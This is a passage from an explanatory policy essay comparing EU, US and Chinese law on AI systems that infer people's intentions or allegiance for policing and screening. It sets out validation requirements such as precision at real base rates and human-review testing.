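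These bans still allow considerable police use of such systems. The ban on predicting individual crimes includes the word "solely", so a score that also relies on objective facts about someone's offences may be legal. That ban also doesn't cover forecasts about places. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools, but not police interviews or border checks. The ban on inferring political opinions has an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

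The Act also leaves a gap for language models, because it defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices but not the meaning of a written message. An employer who is banned from using a camera to look for angry staff could therefore probably have a model search their emails for anger without breaching the ban, although data-protection and employment law would still apply.

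The Act treats lie detectors, reoffending scores and many other tools for police and border agencies as *high-risk*. Developers will have to state how accurate these tools are and design them so that people can oversee them, including by guarding against automation bias. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The earlier date applies to these tools. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

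Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. A separate directive on police data allows such decisions only if a law authorises them and provides a right to human intervention.

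An agency cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding an official who approves every result. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's scoring of a customer was itself an automated decision if a bank relied heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. The same reasoning could apply to an immigration office that nearly always follows a model's assessment, if the GDPR covers the office's work. The court had already ruled out self-learning criteria for screening air passengers.

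### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no comparable federal law on inferring people's intentions, but constitutional protections still matter. Police need probable cause for an arrest, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in a threat case must show that the defendant was at least reckless about whether others would take the words as a threat. A model's classification of a message as threatening does not establish recklessness. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and provide human oversight, but it allowed waivers and excluded national security systems. State legislatures and police departments are still developing their own rules, as Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*.

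China's detailed regulation of AI companies also makes them part of the state's enforcement system. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require companies to act against people who use their services for illegal activities, to keep records, and to report those users to the authorities. The measures also prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, so political speech can lead to a report. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse significant decisions made only by automated means. But state bodies don't have to tell people that they are processing their data if telling them would impede official duties, so people may not know about a decision they could refuse.

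| Question | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May authorities predict who will offend? | Not solely from profiling or personality | No general federal ban | No general ban |
| Can people object to fully automated decisions? | Yes, with exceptions | No general federal right | Yes, but state secrecy weakens it |
| Must companies report users? | Hosting services must report suspected threats to life | Federal law permits emergency disclosures, without a general duty to report threats | Generative AI companies must report illegal activity |

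The European reporting duty comes from the Digital Services Act and applies to hosting services, but it is unclear whether every chatbot counts as one. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets covered companies disclose conversations if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. None of the three systems sets a minimum precision that judgments of intent must meet before a penalty.

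### Prohibition, investigation or validation

People who want to prohibit AI judgements of intent or allegiance argue that nobody can test them properly and that screening frightens people out of lawful speech. A ban also prevents an agency from introducing a tool for mild uses and later using it to impose harsher penalties. The main drawback is that some people do announce real plans, and a ban broad enough to stop software from flagging explicit threats could have left the Florida analyst's former girlfriend in greater danger. A narrower ban could allow software to flag threats while forbidding it to infer disloyalty from opinions, faces or associations.

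A second position is to let AI direct human investigations but never decide penalties. This suits explicit threats, because an investigator can look for a weapon, a target or messages to a victim. It works badly if the investigator has only the model's summary, or if the investigation is itself a punishment, as it was for the girl whom police strip-searched in Tennessee. It also needs a limit on the number of referrals. If a model refers 10,000 people to a team that can properly investigate 100, the team will have to ignore most of the referrals or approve them without checking.

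The third position would allow sanctions after validation. It is attractive because human officials also make mistakes, and a ban could protect a worse human process from competition. But the evidence would have to cover the actual sanction and the population on which the agency plans to use the system. A developer should have to provide the following:

- a definition of what the system predicts, with an outcome that people can observe, such as an attack within a year
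- correct answers that do not come from the model, from annotators' impressions or from police decisions that the model influenced
- tests on new people, including non-targets who share the targets' language, religion and political views
- sensitivity, false positive rate and precision at the real base rate, with margins of error and separate results for each group and language
- a comparison with a simple model and with trained officials who have the same information
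- a test of the human reviewers, using false flags planted among real ones, to measure how many they reject
- a follow-up of people whom the system did not flag, so that evaluators can count missed cases
- access to the underlying evidence for anyone facing a penalty, and an appeal to someone who can overturn it
- independent evaluators who can publish bad results

The trial would also have to be large enough to detect rare false alarms. Pollanen's hypothetical surveillance system, which would wrongly flag about 226 people in a city of a million, would have an 80% chance of producing no false alarms in a trial on 1,000 innocent people. To show that a system met the false positive rate required for detention in the earlier example, developers would need to test it on about 300,000 innocent people without a false alarm.

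These requirements would currently rule out severe sanctions based on inferred hostile intent or allegiance, because the agency would lack reliable correct answers and the sanctions would hide its mistakes. A company that pauses accounts has a better chance of meeting the standard, because it can restore a random sample of them after a quick human check and see what happens. It would need to repeat the tests whenever it replaced the model, since the new one might make different mistakes.
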